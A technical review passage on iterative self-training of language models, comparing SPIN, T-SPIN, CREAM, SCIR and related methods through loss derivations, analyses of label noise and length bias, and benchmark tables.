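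For example, suppose people and the model both give answers A and B equally often. Half of all pairs then contain the same answer twice, a quarter have A chosen over B, and a quarter have B chosen over A. If an update raises the implicit reward of A by 1 relative to B, the loss falls to 0.313 on the A-over-B pairs but rises to 1.313 on the B-over-A pairs. The average loss over all pairs rises from 0.693 to 0.753.

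The loop also shouldn't stop before the model's distribution matches the human one. If the two differ and the model can represent the human distribution, then switching to it lowers the loss for a small enough $\beta$. To first order in $\beta$, the loss falls by $\beta/2$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which is positive whenever the distributions differ.

Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling. More recent work describes it using the theory of imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce demonstrations. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that SPIN's logistic loss can be viewed as minimising a KL divergence between the expert and the model, and concludes that the imitation target limits what the loop can reach. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics,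 also describes SPIN as recovering a model at the level of the demonstrations. SPIN has the same target as supervised training but can get closer to it, perhaps because it makes the model's actual mistakes less likely.

The ceiling applies to the distribution of answers, and benchmark scores need not peak when the model reaches it. For example, a model could do best at arithmetic before its answers fully match a set of chat conversations.

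A loop can also fail to settle at its fixed point. Chen, Deng and colleagues worked out where a round would end if training reached the exact minimum of the loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the human distribution. Suppose people give A 60 per cent of the time and the model gives it 50 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the model reaches 60 per cent in one round. With $\beta = 5$, it moves to 52 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10 and the model overshoots to 98 per cent, after which the next round would send it almost to zero. In general, each round multiplies the distance from the human log odds by $1 - 1/\beta$, so the process converges only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. The first three rounds of the original run used 0.1. They probably avoided these swings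 because two passes at a low learning rate stop far short of the minimum. Raising $\beta$ near the end, as the researchers did, makes sense for the same reason.

### A rerun with five rounds

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran SPIN on the same Zephyr model, again with 50,000 examples from UltraChat200k. They compared it with their own variant, T-SPIN, which changes SPIN in two ways.

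T-SPIN's first change is to add a third answer to every prompt, which the initial model writes once before the loop begins. T-SPIN trains the model to prefer the human answer $y$ to the current generated answer $y'$, and also to prefer $y'$ to this initial answer $y_0$. Wang, Sun and colleagues call the second comparison the historical advantage. As the model improves, $y'$ should become harder to distinguish from $y$ but easier to distinguish from $y_0$. One example prompt asks for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis. The initial model wrote ten questions about the organisation, but by the third round the model was writing a proper letter.

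The second change removes the reference model, so an answer's score is simply its log probability. With the default settings, the loss is

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_\theta(y')\big) + 0.1\,\ell\big(\log \pi_\theta(y') - \log \pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big]$$

where every probability is conditional on the prompt. The second term has no weight in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model.

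The table shows the average score over ten tasks covering mathematics, logic, general knowledge, common sense and following instructions. Zephyr scored 38.56 before the loop. The last row is an ablation, a run with one component (the historical term) removed.

| Ten-task average (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
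| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without the historical term | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

SPIN's average score on the ten tasks peaks in round 3 and then falls by half a point. A drop that small could be chance in a single run, but the decline is larger without IFEval, which checks mechanical instructions such as a minimum number of words. SPIN's IFEval score kept rising, from 14.46 in round 3 to 22.88 in round 5, while the average of the other nine tasks fell from 44.1 to 42.6, its level before training. MMLU fell by more than 4 points, too much to be sampling error on a test of that size.

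This is not an exact replication of the original run. The ten tasks leave out TruthfulQA, which accounted for much of the original gain, and Wang, Sun and colleagues did not carry generated answers over between rounds. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), from the same group, also found that SPIN peaked in the third round and then declined.

T-SPIN improved in every round, although most of its gain came in the second. Nearly nine tenths of the total gain came from GSM8K and IFEval. Zephyr started at 2.76 on IFEval, whereas Mistral-7B, the model Hugging Face built it from, scored 23.63, so some of the improvement on IFEval is probably the recovery of an ability Zephyr had lost.

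The ablation suggests that both changes helped. By round 5, the version without the historical term was 1.2 points ahead of SPIN, and the full method was 1.7 points ahead of that version. The largest difference came in round 2, when the GSM8K score fell from 36.20 to 29.89 without the historical term and rose to 40.64 with it. In a separate test, when Wang, Sun and colleagues restored the reference model but kept the historical term, the average score was lower in every round.

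### A quarter of the examples

Wang, Sun and colleagues present T-SPIN as a method for domains with few expert answers. Zephyr reached 40.65 after supervised training on 50,000 examples and 42.01 after supervised training on all 200,000. T-SPIN passed 42.01 in its second round, using 50,000 examples.

However, Zephyr had already seen all 200,000 examples before either method began, so this comparison can't show how many examples a project would need. Mistral-7B is a cleaner test because it had not been trained on UltraChat200k. Supervised training on the full set raised its ten-task average from 42.51 to 44.17. T-SPIN passed that score in the fourth round, with 44.90, and ended at 45.02. About three quarters of that round's gain came from a ten-point jump on IFEval. SPIN never rose above 42.60, so in this run it added almost nothing to the base model.

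The supervised baseline is also uncertain. In the original paper, another pass over UltraChat200k lowered Zephyr's GSM8K score from 26.76 to 25.85. In the rerun, supervised training on the same data raised it from 25.85 to 42.25. Differences in the training set-up must explain this 16-point gap, which is larger than most of the differences between the methods. The claim that 50,000 examples can match the results of 200,000 is plausible for this kind of chat data, but using fewer examples saves only annotation. T-SPIN needs more computing per example because it generates new answers and trains again in every round.

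### Whether any model becomes optimal

Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute SPIN's instability to a vanishing training signal. They argue that once the generated answer is as good as the human one, the loss becomes constant, so any model minimises it and the model can drift during training.

This is true if the two answers are the same text, since an identical pair has no effect on training. But long answers almost never match, even when they come from the same distribution. If each token of a 200-token answer had a 90 per cent chance of matching, the whole answer would match less than once in a billion attempts.

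When the answers share a distribution but are not identical, the loss is not constant. In the case of A and B above, it rose from 0.693 to 0.753 when the model changed. The expected loss is lowest at the current model, so training keeps the model there. The argument therefore rests on a confusion between identical answers and identical distributions, and only identical answers leave training without any direction.

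The finite number of pairs better explains the instability. Suppose again that A and B are equally likely for both people and the model. Among 100 pairs with different answers, A will often be chosen 55 times by chance, since the standard deviation is 5. Training to the minimum of the loss sets the difference in implicit reward to $\log(55/45) = 0.20$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A grow by a factor of 7.4, and its probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent although there was nothing to learn. At $\beta = 5$, it would reach only 51 per cent.

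Real answers make the problem worse because nearly every text is unique. A large model can lower its training loss by memorising which texts humans wrote, and SPIN presents the same human answers in every round. These random imbalances shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so they would be ten times as large in a project with 500 expert answers as in one with 50,000.

The available measurements can't show whether SPIN had reached this stage when its scores fell, because Wang, Sun and colleagues plot implicit rewards on the training pairs, which a model could separate by memory. The ablation is evidence that a vanishing signal isn't the whole explanation. The version without the historical term has the same weakness when the answers are identical, but its average score levelled off after round 3 instead of falling. Unlike SPIN, it has no reference model, so the way SPIN uses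 its reference model may be part of the cause.

*SPACE* offers a different repair. Wang, Chen and colleagues score each answer separately, as a classifier would. With equal numbers of human and generated answers, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(y')\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

If both answers are the same text, this loss is 1.386 when the model stays where it is and 1.627 when $r$ moves to 1. The loss now penalizes change even on an identical pair, and the human distribution remains the fixed point. On Mistral-7B, SPACE raised the GSM8K score from 37.68 to 46.02, nearly the same as T-SPIN's 45.92. SPACE keeps the reference model and uses no answers from the initial model, so neither of T-SPIN's changes seems essential for a gain of this size.

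### Reward and probability

Because the implicit reward measures only how much an answer's probability has changed, an answer can have the higher reward but still be less likely, as "51" was after the toy step. In the second round of SPIN in the rerun, the human answer had the higher reward but the lower log probability in nearly half of the training pairs. On average, human answers were more probable than generated ones in round 1 and less probable in rounds 2 and 3. Under T-SPIN they stayed more probable throughout, as its loss directly requires.

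A lower log probability for human answers is not always a bad sign, though Wang, Sun and colleagues treat the reversal as a fault of SPIN. A model's own samples tend to be answers to which it assigns high probability, so their average log probability will be higher than that of human answers whenever the model is less varied than the people it imitates. Once the model matches the human distribution, the two averages should be equal, and a loss that keeps rewarding a gap will push the model away from that distribution again.

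T-SPIN's loss can move a model away from the human distribution even when the model already matches it. Suppose people and the model both give answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent. Pairs with A over B are then exactly as common as pairs with B over A, so the first term of the loss is lowest when both kinds have a margin of zero. In SPIN, that happens when the model does not change. In T-SPIN, the margin is the log ratio of the two probabilities, which is zero only when A and B are equally likely, so training moves the model towards 50 per cent each. As the model gives A less often, A becomes more common among the human answers than among the generated ones, which pushes the model back towards A. The two effects balance with A at 67 per cent.

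The equilibrium of the first term alone is therefore a flatter distribution than the human one, and the historical term does not correct this. A flatter model also gives human answers a higher average log probability than its own samples, which is the pattern Wang, Sun and colleagues observed. Five rounds of training may not come near this equilibrium, and T-SPIN's benchmark scores are better than SPIN's. But the proof that SPIN stops when the model matches the human distribution does not apply to T-SPIN.

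### Regularising SPIN

In an earlier attempt at stability, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) changed the opponent and the reference model but not the loss. They noticed, in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, that SPIN's published code differs from the algorithm in the SPIN paper. The code takes rejected answers equally from the last two models, which keeps some older and easier comparisons in the data.

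Alami and colleagues generalised this in a method called α-SPIN. The rejected answers can come from any number of past models, including all of them, an approach that game theorists call fictitious play. The method also adds a second KL penalty, for moving away from the original model. The effect is to replace the reference with a weighted geometric average of the previous model and the original one, normalised to sum to one:

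$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \propto \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

This partly restores the fixed tie to the original model, which is lost when the reference is updated. The tie can easily be too strong. With $\alpha$ below 0.8, the model stayed so close to the original that its scores hardly improved. The reported runs use $\alpha = 0.95$.

The experiments trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, for three rounds. With rejected answers from the last two models, the average on the six leaderboard benchmarks rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.19 after the second and 47.60 after the third. With answers from only the latest model, the averages were 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. More than half of the final gap came from GSM8K, where the two runs ended at 21.23 and 18.12. Their GSM8K scores already differed by 1.1 points after the first round, when the procedures were identical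 because every rejected answer came from the original model. Two runs of the same procedure can therefore differ by about a third of the final GSM8K gap.

The only evidence for the KL penalty and for fictitious play is a set of charts of MT-Bench scores by subject. α-SPIN scored higher than SPIN mainly in the humanities and in science and technology. Adding fictitious play to α-SPIN slightly raised scores in writing and in those same subjects, but slightly lowered them in reasoning.

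## When the model misjudges its own answers

A project that lacks the human answers SPIN needs has to rely on the model's own rankings, some of which will be wrong. Random mistakes mostly slow training, but systematic ones do more damage because the model learns the bias, which can grow from round to round.

### Random errors

The DPO gradient shows why random errors leave a net push of $2p - 1$, and how long that holds. Suppose a ranking rule orders any pair correctly with probability $p$, whatever the pair contains. Let $y_+$ be the answer that is truly better and $y_-$ the other one. Let $m$ be the margin of $y_+$ over $y_-$, and let $g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)$ be the direction that favours the better answer. A correct label moves the parameters along $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,g$. A swapped label reverses both the margin and the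 direction, so the step is $-\beta\,\sigma(m)\,g$. Since $\sigma(-m) = 1 - \sigma(m)$, the expected step is

$$\beta\,\big[p\,\sigma(-m) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m)\big]\,g = \beta\,\big[p - \sigma(m)\big]\,g$$

At the start of a round the margin is zero and $\sigma(m)$ is ½, so the expected step is $(2p-1)\cdot\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g$. With perfect labels it would be $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,g$. Labels that are 65 per cent accurate therefore give an expected step 30 per cent as large as perfect labels would. The 70-billion-parameter Self-Rewarding judge was about 82 per cent accurate on human-written answers, and at that accuracy the step is 64 per cent as large.

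This calculation assumes that errors are independent of the pair and that training has just begun. As the margin grows, the expected step shrinks, reaching zero at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.62 for 65 per cent accuracy and 1.52 for 82 per cent. With perfect labels, the step never reaches zero. A theorem in *ROPO* (2024) leads to the same factor for fully trained models, where random flips multiply the distance between the learned preference probability and one half by $2p - 1$.

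More data can make up for random labelling errors. If gradients vary a lot between pairs, the noise in their average falls with the square root of the number of pairs. A loop with 65 per cent label accuracy then needs about eleven times as many pairs as one with perfect labels, and a loop with 82 per cent accuracy needs about two and a half times as many. A loop can generate the extra pairs with more computation if it has enough prompts.

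Rescaling the loss is of limited help. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for a known error rate by subtracting the estimated contribution of flipped labels and dividing by $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the label accuracy. On average, this restores the update that correct labels would give. But at 65 per cent accuracy it also makes every pair's initial gradient 3.3 times as large, including those of the wrongly labelled pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the error rate of most human labels between 5 and 20 per cent, where the correction is mild. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30 per cent of the labels in a safety dataset and found that every method got worse, including the corrected losses, and that plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips.

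### Errors that lean one way

Two hypothetical judges are each right on 65 per cent of pairs. The better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. The first judge errs at random. The second favours longer answers, so it is always right when the better answer is longer but only 30 per cent of the time when it is shorter.

Both judges push the model towards quality at 30 per cent of full strength. With the random judge, the pushes towards longer and shorter answers cancel out. The biased judge chooses the longer answer in all of the first half of the pairs and 70 per cent of the second, or 85 per cent overall. Its push towards length is therefore 70 per cent of full strength, more than twice its push towards quality. Label accuracy does not reveal this difference between the judges, because it is the same for both. Adding pairs does not help, because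 it strengthens the pushes towards length and quality in the same proportion.

Repeated training can compound a bias toward long answers because the reference model changes between rounds and so does not keep answers near their original length. If the same model also ranks the answers, training may strengthen the bias in its rankings. With the implicit reward, for example, long answers will tend to score higher in the next round if the last round favoured them.

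Features other than length can also work this way. Zhou notes that judges also favour agreeable answers, and majority voting produces a systematic error whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

### Length

Length is the best-documented systematic error, partly because it is easy to measure. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for three rounds. An external 34-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers, so this was not a self-rewarding loop. The first round used the two top-ranked answers to each prompt in an existing dataset, and the model wrote its own answers in later rounds. Without length control, the average answer grew from 1,376 characters to about 5,600, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. Much of the added text was repetition and needlessly complicated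 reasoning.

Their remedy changes the loss for one pair to

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + 0.02\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair starts the round with a weight of 0.12 instead of ½. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88. Long winners therefore still count, but far less than short ones. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of the first round, since the model's answers were still shorter than those of the leading models.

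Chen and colleagues, whose method of ranking by implicit reward is called DICE, put the length penalty into the ranking instead. In the first round, the chosen answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one without the penalty and 21 characters shorter with it. The table compares the two remedies. The DICE rows show one round on Zephyr-7B-beta using only the model's own pairs.

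| Run | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat before the loop | 12.4 | 17.7 | 1,376 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6 | 45.5 | about 5,600 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.3 | 50.5 | 2,045 |
| Zephyr before the loop | 10.7 | 12.7 | – |
| DICE, no penalty | 15.4 | 13.3 | 2,570 |
| DICE, tuned penalty | 19.3 | 18.9 | 2,109 |
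| DICE, twice the tuned penalty | 9.1 | 14.4 | 876 |

DICE gained 6.2 points on the length-controlled measure with the length penalty and 0.6 without it. Doubling the penalty removed most of that gain because the answers became too short to be useful. In the OpenChat run, the penalty lowered the raw win rate by 7 points but raised the length-controlled score by 5.

The OpenChat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose over all three rounds, from 29.4 to 42.1 to 50.5 per cent, a much larger gain than the self-judged loops in this section achieved. However, the reward model was based on GPT-4's rankings, and AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4-based evaluator, so some of the gain may reflect preferences common to both. Results were less favourable on Arena-Hard, where the model scored 20.7 per cent after three penalised rounds, below the 22.1 per cent reached with a single round of ordinary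 DPO. GSM8K accuracy rose from 72.0 to 73.7 per cent in the first round, then fell to 65.8 per cent by the third.

### Ranking by implicit reward

The implicit reward is biased towards longer answers. It is the sum over tokens of the log ratio between two models' probabilities. When the trained model wrote the answer, each term is positive on average, because that average is a KL divergence. Longer answers have more terms, so they tend to get a higher reward.

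Chen and colleagues ran DICE on Zephyr-7B-beta and on a version of Llama-3-8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They describe UltraFeedback as human preferences, although GPT-4 supplied its rankings. In each round the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and training used 9,600 pairs. Zephyr did best with half new pairs and half original ones, and Llama-3 with 90 per cent new pairs. In the baseline loop, the model acted as judge and scored answers out of five. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

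| Win rate (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr, judge | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3, DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3, judge | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

DICE did much better than the judge baseline for two rounds, then lost most of its gain in the third. The baseline also fell by nearly 5 points in the third round on Llama-3, and it had been declining since the second round on Zephyr. DICE's raw win rates fell too, so the length correction did not cause the drop.

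Chen and colleagues guess that the decline came from reusing the same prompts in every round, and that fresh prompts might reduce it. They did not test this. Reuse may well contribute, but judge-based loops can decline without it. In an experiment on Mistral-7B described below, the researchers drew a new random sample of prompts for each round, and the judge-based loop still peaked after the first round.

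Another possible cause is how the model scores its answers. In the first round, the implicit reward reflects what the model learned from UltraFeedback. By the third, it reflects only what the second round changed, and much of that came from the model's own rankings. The replayed pairs restore some of the original information, but a smaller share of it may reach the ranking with each round.

It therefore matters how well an implicit reward works on data it was not trained on. The first-round ranking was fairly good, agreeing with GPT-4o on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. If GPT-4o were always right, that would leave 40 per cent of the full signal. A separate reward model trained on the same preference data agreed on 62.4 per cent, and one trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6 per cent. Each agreement rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

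Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit reward models generalize less well than separate ones. They trained both kinds on the same data, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Both were equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training source, but on other sources the separate reward model was more accurate in more than 90 per cent of the experiments. The implicit reward model's accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at worst.

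These results are compatible. Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr's implicit reward on Zephyr's own answers to prompts from its training set, where it should do best. Lin and colleagues changed the prompts, the source of the answers or both, which is closer to what happens in a loop as the model moves away from its starting point. They also ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B with new prompts. The length-controlled win rate was 10.1 per cent after ordinary DPO. It rose to 13.6 and then 13.9 per cent with the separate reward model, and to 11.0 and then 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward. The separate reward model, which ranked answers better, produced a larger gain in the first round, but neither loop improved much in the second.

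*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested the conjecture that implicit rewards generalise poorly because writing a good answer is harder than recognising one, and found that this does not explain the difference in accuracy.

### Agreement between successive models

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *CREAM*, blame the decline of self-rewarding in small models on forced choices between similarly good answers. When asked for a weekend project, a model might suggest a macramé plant hanger in one answer and a photo display in another. People find both answers good, but the loop has to mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, and training treats that label as certain. Since the same model does the next ranking, it may repeat the arbitrary choice with more confidence. Wang, He and colleagues call the result accumulated bias.

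Their method, CREAM, estimates how far to trust the labels by asking whether two successive models rank the same answers alike:

1. The current model writes five answers to a prompt and ranks them by implicit reward, measured against the initial model.
2. The model from the previous round ranks the same five answers. In the first round there is no earlier reward to use, so the initial model ranks them by log probability.
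3. Kendall's tau compares the two rankings. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.
4. The consistency rate $C$ is $(\tau + 1)/2$, averaged over all prompts.

Suppose one model ranks the answers A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, A, C, E, D. They disagree on two of the ten pairs, so $\tau$ is 0.6 and this prompt contributes 0.8 to the average. Training then uses the softened loss

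$$L = C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1 - C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

in which the second term has the answers swapped. The resulting step is proportional to $C - \sigma(m)$, which is the earlier formula for random errors with $C$ in place of $p$. At the start of a round, softening with $C = 0.8$ thus leaves 60 per cent of the full step, as random errors on a fifth of the labels would. It doesn't improve the direction of that step. Its main benefit is probably that it sets a limit on the margin, so the model cannot become ever more certain of a doubtful label.

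CREAM also cannot single out the doubtful pairs, because its algorithm averages the agreement between rankings over all prompts and applies one value of $C$ to every pair in the round. Wang, He and colleagues nevertheless describe it as learning less from pairs on which the rankings disagree.

The CREAM experiments used Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters, after supervised training on 3,400 human-written examples. Some of the prompts came from the training sets of the five evaluation tasks, which cover science questions, social common sense and arithmetic. The plain loop in the table also ranks answers by implicit reward, because models of this size were poor at judging answers when prompted to. The outside ranker is a separate reward model that also had access to the correct answers to the task questions.

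| Average accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, plain loop | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.1 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3, outside ranker | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, plain loop | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4 | 48.8 | 50.5 | – | – | – |
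| Llama-2, outside ranker | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 | – | – | – |

On Llama-3, the plain loop peaked after one round and had lost 12 points by the fifth. CREAM peaked after the third round and then lost only about 1 point, so it protects well against collapse. On Llama-2, CREAM raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 10 for the outside ranker. Softening a poor ranker's labels limits the harm but can't add the information the ranker lacks.

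Better labels did not fully solve the problem either. With the outside ranker, Llama-3's GSM8K accuracy fell from 80.8 to 76.0 per cent in the second round. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), optimisation alone can cause self-training to regress, even without a misaligned reward.

Gentler training probably accounts for some of CREAM's advantage. After two rounds on Llama-3, the plain loop scored 80.7 and CREAM scored 83.4. Multiplying the plain loop's loss by a quarter raised its score to 81.3, a simple penalty on drift raised it to 81.8, and a value of $C$ set by hand gave 81.3. The 2-point gap between CREAM and the hand-set $C$ is odd. CREAM's computed $C$ is also just one number per round, and the researchers searched for the best fixed value between 0.1 and 0.9, so a well-chosen constant should come close. Some of the gap may be variation between runs.

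*CREAM* gives the consistency rate between the first two trained models as 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in another. If training had used 0.39, the swapped term would have outweighed the normal one and favoured the rejected answers. Accuracy rose, which fits 0.73 better.

Agreement between the next two models reached 0.92, yet CREAM's rankings were still right on no more than about 70 per cent of test pairs. The main weakness of using agreement as a check is that models can agree on wrong rankings. Successive models share most of their training history, and a ranker that always picks the longest answer would agree with itself perfectly. An independent ranker is a better comparison when the model is weak. Replacing the previous round's model with the outside reward model in step 2 raised Llama-2's first-round accuracy from 48.8 to 50.2, but made almost no difference on Llama-3.

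### Agreement between two scores in one model

A model trained with DPO can rank its own answers by judging them through a prompt or by scoring them with its implicit reward. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods disagreed on about half of the pairs in a self-rewarding run on Mistral-7B. On newly generated pairs, the disagreement rate rose from 49.5 to 52.5 per cent over three rounds.

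That is as much disagreement as coin-tossing would produce. If the judge is right with probability $a$, the implicit reward with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, then

$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

When they agree half the time, the left side is zero, so at least one of them must be guessing. Other measurements by Zhou, Guo and colleagues suggest that the judge is guessing, since it was right on only about 50 per cent of the pairs it could rank in a standard test for reward models.

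Their method, SCIR, has the model compute both preference probabilities for a pair at each training step. If one is above 0.7, an extra loss pulls the other towards it and also rewards confidence, so that the two can't agree by both staying at 50 per cent. DPO then trains only on pairs where both probabilities favour the same answer. To reduce other biases, SCIR averages the judge's outputs over two prompt wordings and both orders of the answers, and adds a length penalty in the later rounds.

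Keeping only the pairs on which the two scores agree can help a great deal if the scores' errors are independent. If each is right 65 per cent of the time, they agree on 54.5 per cent of pairs, and 77.5 per cent of those labels are correct. The signal per pair rises from 30 to 55 per cent of full strength. But if both scores favour long answers, they will agree on many wrong labels.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues ran three rounds with 4,000 prompts each. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the outside ranker.

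| Win rate (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, judge | 10.7 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-7B, implicit reward | 10.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.2 |
| Mistral-7B, outside ranker | 10.2 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B, SCIR | 10.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 24.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, judge | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR | 22.1 | 28.8 | 34.8 | 35.0 |

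In the judge-based run on Mistral-7B-Instruct, longer answers accounted for almost all of the apparent improvement. The raw win rate rose in every round, from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent, while the answers nearly doubled in length. The length-corrected win rate was almost the same at the end as at the start.

SCIR gained far more, although on the Instruct model it had almost stopped improving by the third round. Zhou, Guo and colleagues repeated the third round on Mistral-7B with one component removed at a time. Every version still finished between 22.4 and 23.8 per cent, up from 18.5, so no single component explains most of the gain. The model is trained to make two scores agree, so more frequent agreement is expected. The better evidence of improved judgement comes from the Instruct model, where the labels on which both scores agreed also became more accurate from round to round.

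Small models are not always poor judges of their own answers. Self-Rewarding with length control raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 10 points, and that model had already been through much more post-training than Mistral-7B. The strength of the starting model may therefore matter more than the number of parameters.

### Self-preference

Judges also tend to favour text they wrote. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) lists this self-preference among the systematic biases of model judges, along with biases towards length and position. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that measuring such a bias is not enough, because the larger problem arises once an optimiser maximises the biased score.

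In a pure self-rewarding loop, though, the model judges only its own answers. A fixed bonus for its own writing would apply to every answer and cancel when they are compared, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO. The bias could still affect the ranking if the bonus were larger for the answers most typical of the model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version, in which an answer's score is its log probability, so each round makes the most likely answers even more likely. A fixed bonus would also affect the ranking if the loop compared the model's answers with those of other models or people, because only the model's own answers would receive it.

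The experiments with CREAM, SCIR and DICE did not measure self-preference separately, so its share of their errors is unknown. One way to estimate it would be to take pairs of equally long answers on which the model and an outside judge disagree, and count how often the model picked the answer it assigns the higher probability.

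## When the training answers become too alike

Even with perfect labels, repeated training can stall, because the model learns from differences between answers and training tends to reduce them. The chosen and rejected answers in each pair become more similar, which weakens the training signal. The model's answers as a whole also become less varied, so it may stop producing the less common solutions that some problems need.

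### Why similar pairs teach less

The first training step on a pair follows $g$, the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log probabilities. Label accuracy only scales that step, so if $g$ shrinks, better labels can't restore the signal.

A simplified model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose an answer's log probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a normalising term, and training adjusts the weights. The normalising term is the same for both answers, so $g$ is exactly the difference between their feature vectors. If each vector has length 1 and their cosine similarity is $c$, then

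$$\|g\|^2 = 2(1 - c)$$

A small gradient step lowers the loss on the pair in proportion to $\|g\|^2$. When $c$ rises from 0.64 to 0.86, $\|g\|^2$ falls from 0.72 to 0.28, so the same step lowers the loss by 61 per cent less.

A smaller gradient isn't always a problem, because AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If every gradient shrank tenfold, the steps would stay about as large as before. The greater danger is that the answers still differ in incidental wording when they barely differ in quality. The wording differences then make up more of each step, so a larger share of the training goes into learning noise.

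### Rejecting the initial model's answers

Wang and colleagues, who derived the bound on $g$ in terms of internal representations, measured this convergence in a Self-Rewarding run on Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen and rejected answers from each round. Over four rounds, the gap between the two sets of scores shrank ninefold, and the answers' internal representations became more similar.

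Their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, widens the gap by using answers from an earlier and a later model:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The worst of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
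4. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current model on the upgraded pairs, starting again from where it stood before step 3.

Suppose the current model's answers to the basil question score between 4.3 and 4.7. An ordinary loop would pair two answers 0.4 points apart. If the initial model's worst answer scores 2.7 and the future model's best scores 4.9, pairing those two widens the gap to 2.2 points.

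The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The model scored 8.7 before the loop.

| Win rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| With the initial model's answers only | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Full method | 20.5 | 27.9 | – | – |

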